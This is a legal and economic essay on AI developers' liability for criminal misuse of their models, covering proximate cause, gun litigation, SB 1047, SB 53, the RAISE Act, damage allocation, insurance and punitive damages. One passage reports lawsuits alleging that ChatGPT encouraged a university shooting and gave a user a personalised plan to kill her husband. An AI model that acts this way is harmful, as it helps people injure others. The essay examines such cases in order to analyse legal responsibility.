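Courts once tended to hold that any deliberate crime by a third party broke the causal link between a defendant's earlier carelessness and the harm, but most now do so only if the crime was unforeseeable. If the defendant's conduct was careless because it created a risk of such a crime, the crime does not end liability. A landlord who ignores a broken lock can still be liable for harm done by an intruder, since the lock was meant to keep intruders out.

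A filter that stops a model from writing malicious code has the same purpose as the lock. The developer needs to have foreseen only this general kind of harm, not the particular attacker or hospital, so much depends on how broadly a judge describes the harm. Somebody will almost certainly try to use a capable model to break into a network, but it is much less obvious that a break-in will delay one patient's treatment on one night. Criminals have attacked so many hospitals that the patient should succeed even if the judge describes the harm fairly narrowly.

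A developer's own warnings help a plaintiff show that misuse was foreseeable. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that without safeguards the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity "could be misused to cause serious damage", in a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes. After publishing that warning, the company would have difficulty persuading a jury that it did not foresee misuse. But in the same passage Anthropic explained that it had arranged for a less capable model to answer some requests, which would help it argue that it had not breached its duty of care. A developer would gain little by keeping quiet, because warnings from outside experts also make misuse foreseeable, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out.

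Several pending suits raise the question of what a developer knew about a particular user. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has moved to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Another suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that the chatbot gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" to murder her husband.

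OpenAI's argument may be harder to make about the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has acknowledged that it banned the attacker's account months earlier but did not tell the police. Dupré (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, that plaintiffs had filed 30 new suits over the shooting. The plaintiffs still have to show that the company should have expected violence. In all these cases, OpenAI ran the model and could examine the conversations. A plaintiff suing over an open-weight model would have to rely on the general risk of misuse instead.

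### The comparison with gun makers

Foreseeability may not be enough to establish liability, because a judge can rule that the defendant had no duty to prevent the misuse, so the case never reaches a jury. Ramakrishnan cites the Third Restatement's example of car dealers, some of whose customers will foreseeably drive without a licence. Courts have held that dealers need not check for one. Selling cars is an ordinary and accepted business, and the Restatement urges similar caution about gun shops.

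The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that liability should attach to particular applications of AI, not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to hold that developers should never be liable for misuse, but leaves open how far their duty should extend.

Gun litigation shows that courts may also refuse to hold manufacturers liable for third-party misuse at all. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with illegally obtained handguns argued that the manufacturers had distributed their guns carelessly. New York's highest court held that the manufacturers owed the victims no duty, citing the manufacturers' limited control over the criminals and the very large number of possible plaintiffs.

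Congress then limited such suits across the country. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most civil suits against makers and sellers of guns and ammunition over harm from criminal misuse. It has six exceptions:

1. suits against someone convicted of supplying a gun knowing that it would be used in a violent crime
2. suits against a seller who supplied a person likely to misuse the gun, or whose violation of a safety law counts as negligence
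3. suits over a knowing violation of a statute on the sale or marketing of guns, if the violation proximately caused the harm
4. claims for breach of contract or warranty
5. claims that a defect in the gun caused an injury during proper or foreseeable use
6. enforcement suits by the US Attorney General

Under the exception for defects, if someone fired the gun deliberately and committed a crime by doing so, the court must treat that act as the only proximate cause of the harm. Congress thus decided by statute a question that judges would otherwise have decided case by case. A legislature could write the opposite rule for AI, under which a court could not treat a user's deliberate crime as the only proximate cause.

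Plaintiffs have relied most on the exception for statutory violations. In 2019 the Connecticut Supreme Court let families of Sandy Hook school shooting victims sue Remington under the state's unfair trade practices law over its marketing of the rifle used in the attack. The families settled for $73 million in 2022. But in 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a suit by Mexico because it had not plausibly alleged that manufacturers helped dealers make illegal sales. New York passed a statute in 2021 that requires gun companies to keep reasonable controls over their sales, partly so that victims could use the exception.

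Congress has not given AI developers a similar shield, though some proposals would protect them from liability for users' misuse. The reasoning in *Hamilton* also fits hosted models badly, because a developer running a model on its own servers can still refuse a request or close an account, while a gun maker loses control of its product once it is sold. Publishing a model's weights is more like selling a gun, since the developer gives up that control.

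Litigation over car theft is a more favourable comparison for plaintiffs. Hyundai and Kia left a common anti-theft device out of many American models, and thieves used social media to share the method for stealing them. In 2023 a federal judge in California allowed negligence and nuisance claims by a group of cities to go ahead. The patient's complaint is similar to that of the cities, which was that the manufacturers had omitted a known and affordable safeguard against crime.

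### The wording of SB 1047

A statute could remove much of this uncertainty for the patient. It could provide that certain kinds of misuse do not break the causal chain, specify which safeguards a careful developer uses, and set a rule for help that the attacker could have found elsewhere. The fullest American attempt is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

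The bill required developers to take reasonable care to implement safeguards against "critical harm" that a large model "caused or materially enabled". Such harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, if the model had carried out the attack or provided "precise instructions" for it.

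Since the duty was to guard against other people's crimes, a court could hardly have treated those crimes as outside the developer's responsibility. But the bill did not state this directly or define "materially enabled". To leave less to judges, a legislature could add that a third party's use of a model for a listed purpose does not relieve the developer of liability for the harm.

Under SB 1047, courts judging a developer's safeguards were to consider the quality of its written safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", and the bill contained no list of approved filters. Such a test can keep up with the technology better than a fixed list, but it gives a developer less certainty about whether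 it has done enough. The comparison with competitors also works poorly if all of them are careless.

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources "other than a covered model or covered model derivative". In general, covered models were those that cost over $100 million to train. A developer could therefore argue that the information was available in a library book, but not that it was available from a rival's covered model. This would stop five careless developers from each arguing that the attacker would have used another's model. It would not make all five pay, because only the developer whose model the attacker used had enabled the attack.

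The exclusion left gaps. A smaller AI model counted as an alternative source, so a developer could have pointed to a cheap open-weight model that gave the same instructions. The exclusion also applied only to information. A model that wrote and tested a working program for the attacker would have supplied labour as well, and the bill was unclear about how to treat that labour.

Only the Attorney General could have sued under the bill. For a first violation that caused injury or property damage, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages and punitive damages, but the bill did not specify whether victims would receive the money.

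The loss in Case A is too small to count as a critical harm. But the duty to install safeguards applied before any harm occurred, and the bill left other laws in place. The patient might have used a violation of that duty as evidence of negligence, if a judge accepted that a law about catastrophes was also meant to prevent an attack on one hospital.

### What California and New York enacted instead

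SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), is a pared-down successor to SB 1047 by the same author. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* notes that legislators removed several testing and safety requirements from it. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, but the statute omits SB 1047's general duty to take reasonable care over safeguards and its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

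New York's legislature came closer to writing a rule on intervening crime in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The bill attributed harm caused by a human attacker to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

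That clause was stricter than ordinary tort law in one respect, since a crime can be foreseeable without being probable. It also made the developer's responsibility depend on whether a precaution would have worked. It would not have changed the rules for the patient's own suit, because the act created no private right to sue and left other laws unchanged.

The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) then removed the clause by replacing the entire text with one modelled on California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

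| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human misuse covered | Weapons of mass destruction, major attacks on critical infrastructure and comparable harms | Weapons of mass destruction, subject to the three conditions | Expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction |
| Safeguards | Reasonable care to implement appropriate ones | Appropriate ones against unreasonable risk | Those in the developer's own framework |
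| Information available elsewhere | Excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably get it without a covered model | No rule | Excluded if public in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model |

The newer wording on available information is tougher on developers in one way, because no general-purpose AI model, however small, counts as an alternative source. But this wording only helps define which risks a developer must assess and report. Both statutes also cover a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If an attacker used a model's code to shut down every hospital in the state but directed the attack personally, the statutes generally would not cover it.

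### Dividing the damages

Several parties may be liable for the same injury, such as a developer with weak safeguards, a deployer that ignored warnings and the attacker. The jury usually gives each a percentage of the fault. State law then determines who bears the loss when one of them can't pay.

Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full award from any liable defendant. A defendant that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the others, a right called contribution. Under several-only liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so if one cannot pay, the victim bears the loss of that share. Many states mix the two rules. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole award only if it bears more than half of the responsibility. In California, defendants are generally jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each owes only its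 own share for pain and suffering.

Suppose a victim has $10 million in damages, $6 million for economic loss and $4 million for pain and suffering. The jury assigns 30 per cent of the fault to the developer and 70 per cent to a deployer that has gone bankrupt and can pay nothing.

| Rule | Developer pays | Victim goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $10 million | Nothing |
| Several only | $3 million | $7 million |
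| Texas | $3 million | $7 million |
| California | $7.2 million | $2.8 million |

The California figure is the full $6 million plus 30 per cent of $4 million. Under joint and several liability, the developer has a worthless $7 million claim against the deployer.

Joint liability gives a developer a reason to check that its business customers are competent and insured. Under the several-only rule, a developer can leave the riskiest work to thinly funded customers at little cost to itself. But under joint liability, a developer with a small share of the fault may have to pay nearly all the damages, so it may refuse to supply start-ups.

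In Case A, a jury might reasonably assign 80 per cent of the blame to the attacker. If it divides the remaining 20 per cent in the same proportions as before, the developer's share is 6 per cent. Under several-only liability, a victim who lost $10 million would then receive $600,000 from the developer. A worse crime would lead the jury to blame the attacker more and so reduce what the developer owes for failing to prevent it.

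The Restatement avoids this result by holding a defendant that failed to guard against a specific risk of deliberate harm liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), where an unknown gunman had shot a customer in a Walmart car park, Florida's highest court likewise did not let the businesses reduce what they owed by blaming the gunman. In 2023 the state's legislature changed the rule for claims against property owners, and juries in those cases must now consider the criminal's fault. An AI statute should state expressly whether a defendant also owes the wrongdoer's share, because this can matter more to the victim than the definition of reasonable care.

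### Fine-tuners and deployers

Ramakrishnan describes a developer that supplies a model to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases. A patient receives a wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan thinks that the university may properly be liable, but that no court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had some reason to expect the university's carelessness. Courts have similarly treated the maker of a sound component when another company builds the component into a defective product, partly because the maker can't easily insure against every possible use.

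Under SB 1047, anyone who spent more than $10 million and used a large amount of computing power to fine-tune a model became the developer of the new model. Otherwise, the original developer generally still had to take reasonable care that altered copies would not enable a critical harm. This duty mattered most for open-weight models, since people can often remove their safeguards cheaply.

The U.S. Senate text of the AI LEAD Act, by contrast, covers products that are unreasonably dangerous when "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner", which would help the patient in Case A. A deployer becomes liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the product or intentionally misuses it. But a modification counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. The university's fine-tuning was authorised, so the patient would have to argue that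 the university was itself a developer because it had helped design the product.

The bill also makes a deployer liable for the developer's fault if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. It has no matching rule for a deployer that can't pay, so it wouldn't help the victim in the $10 million example. If the developer were bankrupt instead, the deployer could owe the entire sum. Because "deployer" includes people who use AI for personal purposes, an individual using a foreign company's model could in theory have to pay for that company's mistakes.

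If both contributed to the harm, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This wording combines two incompatible rules, and Congress would need to choose one. The developer in the example owes $10 million if the wording means joint liability, but $3 million if it limits each party to its own portion.

### Moving the loss by contract

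Firms can also reallocate the loss among themselves through an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's liability. The clause does not bind the victim, who can still sue either firm. If a solvent deployer has agreed to indemnify the developer in full, the developer in the example can recover everything it pays, including the $3 million for its own fault, so it has much less financial reason to be careful. If the deployer is bankrupt, the developer recovers nothing under the indemnity.

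SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to another party in exchange for access to the developer's products. The AI LEAD Act bars developers from using contracts with deployers to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. Its wording does not clearly cover an indemnity, which shifts the cost of liability to another party without changing the victim's rights.

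A complete ban on customers indemnifying developers could prevent some sensible bargains. A security company might need a model with fewer safeguards to test its clients' networks, and it can watch its own staff better than the developer can. It seems reasonable for that company to accept the extra risk. A legislature could allow such indemnities only for harm the customer was better placed to prevent, and only if the customer carried enough insurance to pay.

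### Unknown attackers and long chains

Joint liability can make a developer pay an absent attacker's share of the damages, but only if the plaintiff can first prove whose model the attacker used. Even then, if nobody catches the attacker, the jury will know little about the attacker's skill or resources, so the percentages of fault it assigns will be guesses. The developer will also have nobody to pursue for contribution.

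Liability is even harder to assign when the chain is longer. One company might publish a model, a second might train a smaller one on the first model's outputs, and a hobbyist might remove the safeguards before an attacker downloads the result. The first version of the RAISE Act partly addressed this by counting some models trained on another model's outputs as frontier models. But its duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models, so a small firm in the middle of the chain would have been exempt.

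A statute can assign responsibility for models that people copy or alter, because each step involves an identifiable product, but it cannot sensibly do so for published research or competitive pressure. In Weil's example of such pressure, Meta's release of a model eventually leads OpenAI to take less care. Every leading developer influences the others in these ways. A court that counted such influence as a cause would have to hold all of them liable for almost every accident, with no way to decide how much each should pay.

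## Harm greater than the developer can pay

Joint liability helps a victim only if the developer has the money to pay. Any frontier developer could pay for the harm from the attack on one hospital in Case A. If its model helped someone shut down a regional power grid or release a pathogen, the damages could exceed the company's assets. Economists call a firm in that position judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models accidents in which the party at fault has fewer assets than the harm it might cause. Such a party weighs the cost of a precaution against only the damages it could pay, and ignores any harm beyond that amount.

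### What the developer stands to lose

In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer has assets of $5 billion and a model that might cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. Without precautions, the risk is 2 per cent. The developer can choose a basic, an advanced or a comprehensive safety regime, each more expensive and more effective than the last.

Under strict liability, the developer loses its $5 billion whenever the catastrophe happens, so its expected liability is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by $5 billion. Society's expected loss is that probability multiplied by $200 billion. The totals below include the cost of the regime.

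| Safety regime | Cost of regime | Remaining risk | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer chooses the basic regime, although the comprehensive one would leave society $1.61 billion better off.

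Moving from the basic regime to the advanced one costs another $40 million and cuts the risk by half a percentage point. The developer gains only if victims could collect more than $8 billion, because half a per cent of $8 billion is $40 million. The comprehensive regime costs a further $150 million and cuts the risk by another 0.4 percentage points, so the developer would choose it only if victims could collect more than $37.5 billion.

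Under negligence, the developer can avoid ruin by taking reasonable care. If courts treat the advanced regime as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it spends $50 million and owes nothing after a catastrophe. Doing less would cost it at least $60 million, so it complies. But if courts require the comprehensive regime, compliance costs $200 million, and the developer does better by choosing the basic regime and risking bankruptcy. With $5 billion at stake, it will meet a standard only if compliance costs less than $60 million.

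Negligence has a bigger advantage where a precaution would make the disaster smaller rather than less likely. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in damage, while the other is more profitable but carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers could use this prospect to argue for better testing, an argument they would not have under strict liability.

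### What the arithmetic assumes

The figures assume that the developer cares only about expected profit and knows the risks, that courts apply a predictable standard, and that victims can always prove their case. They also assume that spending on safety doesn't reduce the $5 billion available to victims.

Economists have questioned the last assumption. According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a 2002 article, negligence produces more care if precautions take effort, as in Shavell's model, but strict liability produces more if they cost money. A firm that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway, so it buys them partly at its victims' expense. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* describes how limited assets can even lead to excessive care, though never where precautions only reduce the size of the harm. In the example, the effect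 is too small to change the developer's choices, because at a risk of 0.5 per cent the $50 million regime effectively costs it $49.75 million.

The assumption about proof matters much more. A developer that uses the basic regime when courts require the advanced one doubles the risk of catastrophe from 0.5 to 1 per cent. Half of the catastrophes under the basic regime would therefore have happened even under the advanced regime. If courts could identify those cases and excuse the developer, its expected liability would be 0.5 per cent of $5 billion, or $25 million. Adding the $10 million cost of the basic regime brings the total to $35 million, less than the $50 million cost of complying, so the developer would choose the basic regime after all.

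If courts enforced tortious-aspect causation perfectly, negligence would do no better than strict liability at inducing care. It does better only if courts hold a careless developer liable even for some disasters that proper care would not have prevented. Relaxed proof or a statutory presumption of causation would have that effect.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

The $5 billion in the example is the amount victims could collect, which may be far less than the value investors put on a company. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. When it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, it reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11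 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

The company auctioned its assets in December. A firm called Smirks and Pangs won the app, brand and models with a bid of over $32 million, as the company reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. Together the bids come to about a twentieth of the company's 2023 valuation. Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A judge was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

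The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). A buyer on those terms gets the chatbot without having to compensate the people it has already injured, who must claim against the sale proceeds instead. Secured lenders and the professionals running the bankruptcy normally get paid first, and injured people share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. Someone who discovers an injury years later may find that nothing remains.

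Character.AI told the court that "potential litigation related liabilities" had contributed to its financial trouble, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). But computing cost it $10 million a month in 2025, while its subscription revenue never exceeded $2.8 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that liability drives AI companies out of business, though it is much better evidence that victims can't count on a start-up's valuation to cover their claims.

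The five families who had already settled were in a stronger position because Google, which could have paid any plausible award, was also a defendant.

### A developer with nothing left to lose

A developer that already faces ruin may take risks that a solvent one would refuse. Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets and owes $6 billion to its creditors. If nothing changes, its owners will get nothing. It could release a new model without proper testing, with three possible results:

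| Result | Chance | What society gains or loses | What the owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model earns $10 billion | 20% | +$10 billion | $9 billion |
| The model earns nothing | 70% | $0 | $0 |
| The model causes $50 billion of harm | 10% | −$50 billion | $0 |

On average, the release costs society $3 billion but is worth $1.8 billion to the owners. Higher damages wouldn't deter them, because they keep nothing after a disaster whatever the court awards. In the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, some insolvent lenders similarly made speculative investments because deposit insurance would absorb the losses.

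A developer's owners may have reason to gamble even if nobody has sued it, for example if it expects to fail unless it releases a model before a rival does. Liability can also create this incentive, because one large judgment may leave a solvent developer's owners better off gambling.

Financial trouble can weaken safety even when a developer doesn't gamble. Bot Mutiny reports that many employees left Character.AI because they doubted it would survive. A developer in decline could lose the people who monitor its models while millions of customers still use them.

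A legislature could require regulators to act before a developer runs out of money. Since 1991, American banking regulators have had to restrict a bank's activities as its capital falls below set levels. A similar statute for AI could bar a developer from releasing more dangerous models once its assets fell below a minimum. The regulator would need reliable accounts, though, and would have to judge the value of assets such as model weights, which may be worth little after an accident.

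### Compulsory insurance

A statute can increase the amount at stake by requiring developers to hold minimum assets or buy liability insurance. According to Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compulsory insurance tends to improve firms' incentives to be careful if the insurer can observe how careful they are, and to weaken those incentives if it can't.

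Suppose a strict liability rule required Ramakrishnan's developer to carry $10 billion of insurance. An insurer that could observe the developer's safety regime would need to charge at least $100 million for the basic regime and $50 million for the advanced one, ignoring the insurer's own costs. Including the developer's spending and the risk to its own $5 billion, the basic regime would cost $160 million and the advanced one $125 million, so the developer would choose the advanced one. The comprehensive regime would be the cheapest only if the statute required more than $32.5 billion of insurance.

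If the insurer couldn't tell the regimes apart, it would charge the same premium for both, and the developer would return to the basic one. The developer would also have less incentive to prevent smaller accidents. Without insurance, it would pay for a $4 billion accident out of its own assets, but with a $10 billion policy at a fixed premium and no excess, it would pay nothing beyond the premium.

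Shavell also points out that such requirements may keep firms with few assets out of an activity even when it would be desirable for them to take part. A university that trains a modest model for medical research might be unable to afford the insurance. Weil would scale the requirement to a model's dangerous capabilities, which would spare most small developers, but someone would have to measure those capabilities reliably.

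### What insurers offer and exclude

Insurers sell far less cover than these examples require. In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. That much cover would raise the amount claimants could collect from the developer in Ramakrishnan's example from $5 billion to $5.3 billion, well below the $8 billion needed to make the advanced regime worth buying.

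Some insurers have moved to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If an insurer adds the broadest of these to a business's general liability policy, the policy doesn't cover injury or property damage arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted an even broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes.

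Specialist firms have begun selling the missing cover for AI losses. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 for losses from AI tools that perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own safety standard. Policy limits of tens of millions of dollars may be enough for a deployer whose customer-service agent makes an expensive mistake, but they are too small for a developer whose model might cause a catastrophe.

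Insurers worry especially about many claims arriving at once. A flaw in a popular model could injure the customers of thousands of insured businesses on the same day, whereas a fire in one factory doesn't make a fire in another more likely. An executive at the insurance broker Aon has said the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company but not thousands of simultaneous losses from one AI failure.

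If a legislature required $10 billion of insurance that nobody sold, it would in effect ban the activity. A ban may be right for some models, but legislators should choose it deliberately. They could also accept other proof that a developer can pay, such as money held in trust or a guarantee from a wealthy parent company.

### The record of cyber insurance

Insurers might reduce risk by inspecting developers and charging careless ones more. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that this would work well for AI, because the results in cybersecurity have been largely disappointing. Cyber insurers had little reliable evidence about which precautions prevented attacks, and many assessed customers through questionnaires. An insurer that demanded expensive improvements also risked losing the customer to a competitor.

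Insurers had more success reducing the cost of an attack after it happened, partly by sending in lawyers. With the economist Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to cyberattacks. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to put their findings in writing, in case a plaintiff obtained them. This may have saved money on lawsuits, but it deprived companies and insurers of information that could have prevented later attacks.

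Some of the evidence is encouraging. After ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, cyber insurers began to require specific precautions, such as a second proof of identity when employees log in. They knew what to require because they had paid enough claims to see what went wrong. Insurers covering AI catastrophes could learn this way only after many catastrophes had happened.

Frontier AI insurance differs from cybersecurity insurance in having very few customers, each needing a very large policy. An insurer could therefore afford to keep engineers at each developer, much as nineteenth-century boiler insurers employed engineers to inspect boilers. But nobody yet knows how to recognize a dangerous AI model as well as those engineers could recognize a dangerous boiler, and the developers employ many of the people best able to learn how.

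### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress faced a similar shortage of insurance when it wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress extended in 2024 until the end of 2065, now provides compensation in two layers.

Under the US Price-Anderson Act, the operator of a large nuclear reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $166 million for each of its large reactors, in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers together come to about $16 billion, and liability is capped at that total. If the harm is greater, the act commits Congress to consider further compensation but doesn't guarantee any particular amount.

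In return, operators can lose several defences. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", they can't argue that they took reasonable care or that the victim was partly at fault, and they have less scope to argue that a claim came too late. Victims must still prove that radiation caused their injuries. The commission declined to make this declaration after the country's best-known nuclear accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the operator did not lose these defences.

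The US Supreme Court upheld the Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability for nuclear accidents in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), when the cap was only $560 million. A similar cap for AI would therefore probably be constitutional, at least if it came with a reasonable scheme for paying victims.

The scheme is better at compensating people than at deterring carelessness. Most of the $16 billion comes from companies that had nothing to do with the accident, so that money doesn't increase what the careless operator stands to lose. The cap may even reduce that amount. If an AI statute capped the loss of Ramakrishnan's developer at $500 million, the developer's expected cost would be $10 million with no precautions and $15 million with the basic regime, so it would take no precautions.

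Congress could accept a cap on nuclear liability, which weakens the incentive to prevent accidents, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects reactors. An AI statute that copied the cap but not the inspections would remove much of that incentive without replacing it.

Shared payments give each company a reason to care about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose experts inspect its members' plants. AI developers might do the same if each had to pay for the others' disasters. But there are far fewer of them, so each would have to pay a larger share. If eight developers shared the cost, each would have to promise $2 billion to match the nuclear fund and $25 billion to cover a $200 billion catastrophe. They are also closer rivals than electricity companies and would be reluctant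 to show one another their models.

A government could instead build up a fund in advance by taxing AI use, as the United States does for oil spills with a tax on each barrel. Victims would then have money to claim even if the developer no longer existed. The tax would do little to improve safety unless its rate depended on how dangerous each developer's models were.

### Making owners and officers pay

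Removing a cap on liability doesn't increase what a company is able to pay. Japan set no cap on nuclear operators' liability, but after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could not cover the cost on its own. The Japanese government has estimated that cost at over 20 trillion yen. The state had to advance most of the money and took control of the company.

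A legislature could require the company's shareholders to pay some of the damages. Shareholders normally can't lose more than they invested. But until the 1930s, American law made the shareholders of most national banks liable for a further sum, up to the face value of their shares, if the bank failed. If the shareholders of Ramakrishnan's developer had to contribute another $5 billion after a catastrophe, victims could collect $10 billion. The shareholders would then want the advanced regime, but not the comprehensive one.

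Collecting from thousands of shareholders would be slow, and many would sell their shares at the first sign of trouble. Making a parent company liable for its AI subsidiary would be simpler. Courts generally treat the two as separate, so a corporate group can keep its most dangerous work in a company with few assets. A parent the size of Alphabet could pay far more than $37.5 billion. BP has paid more than $60 billion over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

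Holding parent companies liable for harm caused by their subsidiaries might also discourage firms from splitting themselves up to avoid liability. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) estimated that firms trying to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American companies by about a fifth between 1967 and 1980. But such a rule would not cover companies that hire independent start-ups to do risky work, so a statute would need to make those customers liable too.

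Officers have much less money than their companies. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen, nearly $100 billion, for failing to prepare for a tsunami. They could never have paid it, and an appeal court overturned the order in 2025.

Personal liability can change an officer's behaviour even if the damages are smaller than the harm. An officer who approves a $200 million safety regime spends the company's money, but damages would come out of the officer's own savings. Even a small chance of losing a home could therefore persuade an officer to approve a large safety budget. The danger is that officers will become too cautious and hold back useful models, or that only reckless people will take the job. As with liability for failing to investigate, personal liability also works only if the company can't reimburse the officer.

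### Charging for the catastrophe before it happens

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) uses the term "uninsurable risks" for risks of harm so large that a court could not in practice enforce an award. Weil proposes collecting money while the developer can still pay. If a smaller accident shows that the developer ran such a risk, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened.

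Suppose a flaw in a model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $20 million accident and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer could pay only $5 billion after the catastrophe, leaving $195 billion unpaid. The expected unpaid harm is 0.1 per cent of $195 billion, or $195 million. To make the developer bear it, a court would have to award ten times that amount, $1.95 billion, in punitive damages after the smaller accident, because that accident has only a 10 per cent chance of happening. The developer could afford this award, and the prospect of paying it would be a strong reason to fix the flaw.

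The award depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If an expert persuaded the jury that the chance of catastrophe was 1 per cent, the same formula would give $19.5 billion, which the developer couldn't pay. A developer might also prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore scale the award to how much the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. The method also works only if smaller accidents happen first, as Weil concedes.

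American law usually allows punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour. A legislature could drop that requirement, but the constitutional guarantee of due process would still limit the size of the award.

*BMW v. Gore* (1996) concerned a new car that BMW had repainted without telling the buyer. He was awarded $4,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court found the punitive award grossly excessive. It told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct.

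In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court rejected a punitive award of $145 million, on top of $1 million in compensation, against an insurer that had treated a customer dishonestly after a car accident. It said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Utah's highest court then reduced the award to about $9 million. In the example, Weil's formula requires punitive damages of 97.5 times the compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be $180 million. The developer would then expect to pay $18 million in punitive damages, less than a tenth of the $195 million it would expect to pay under the formula.

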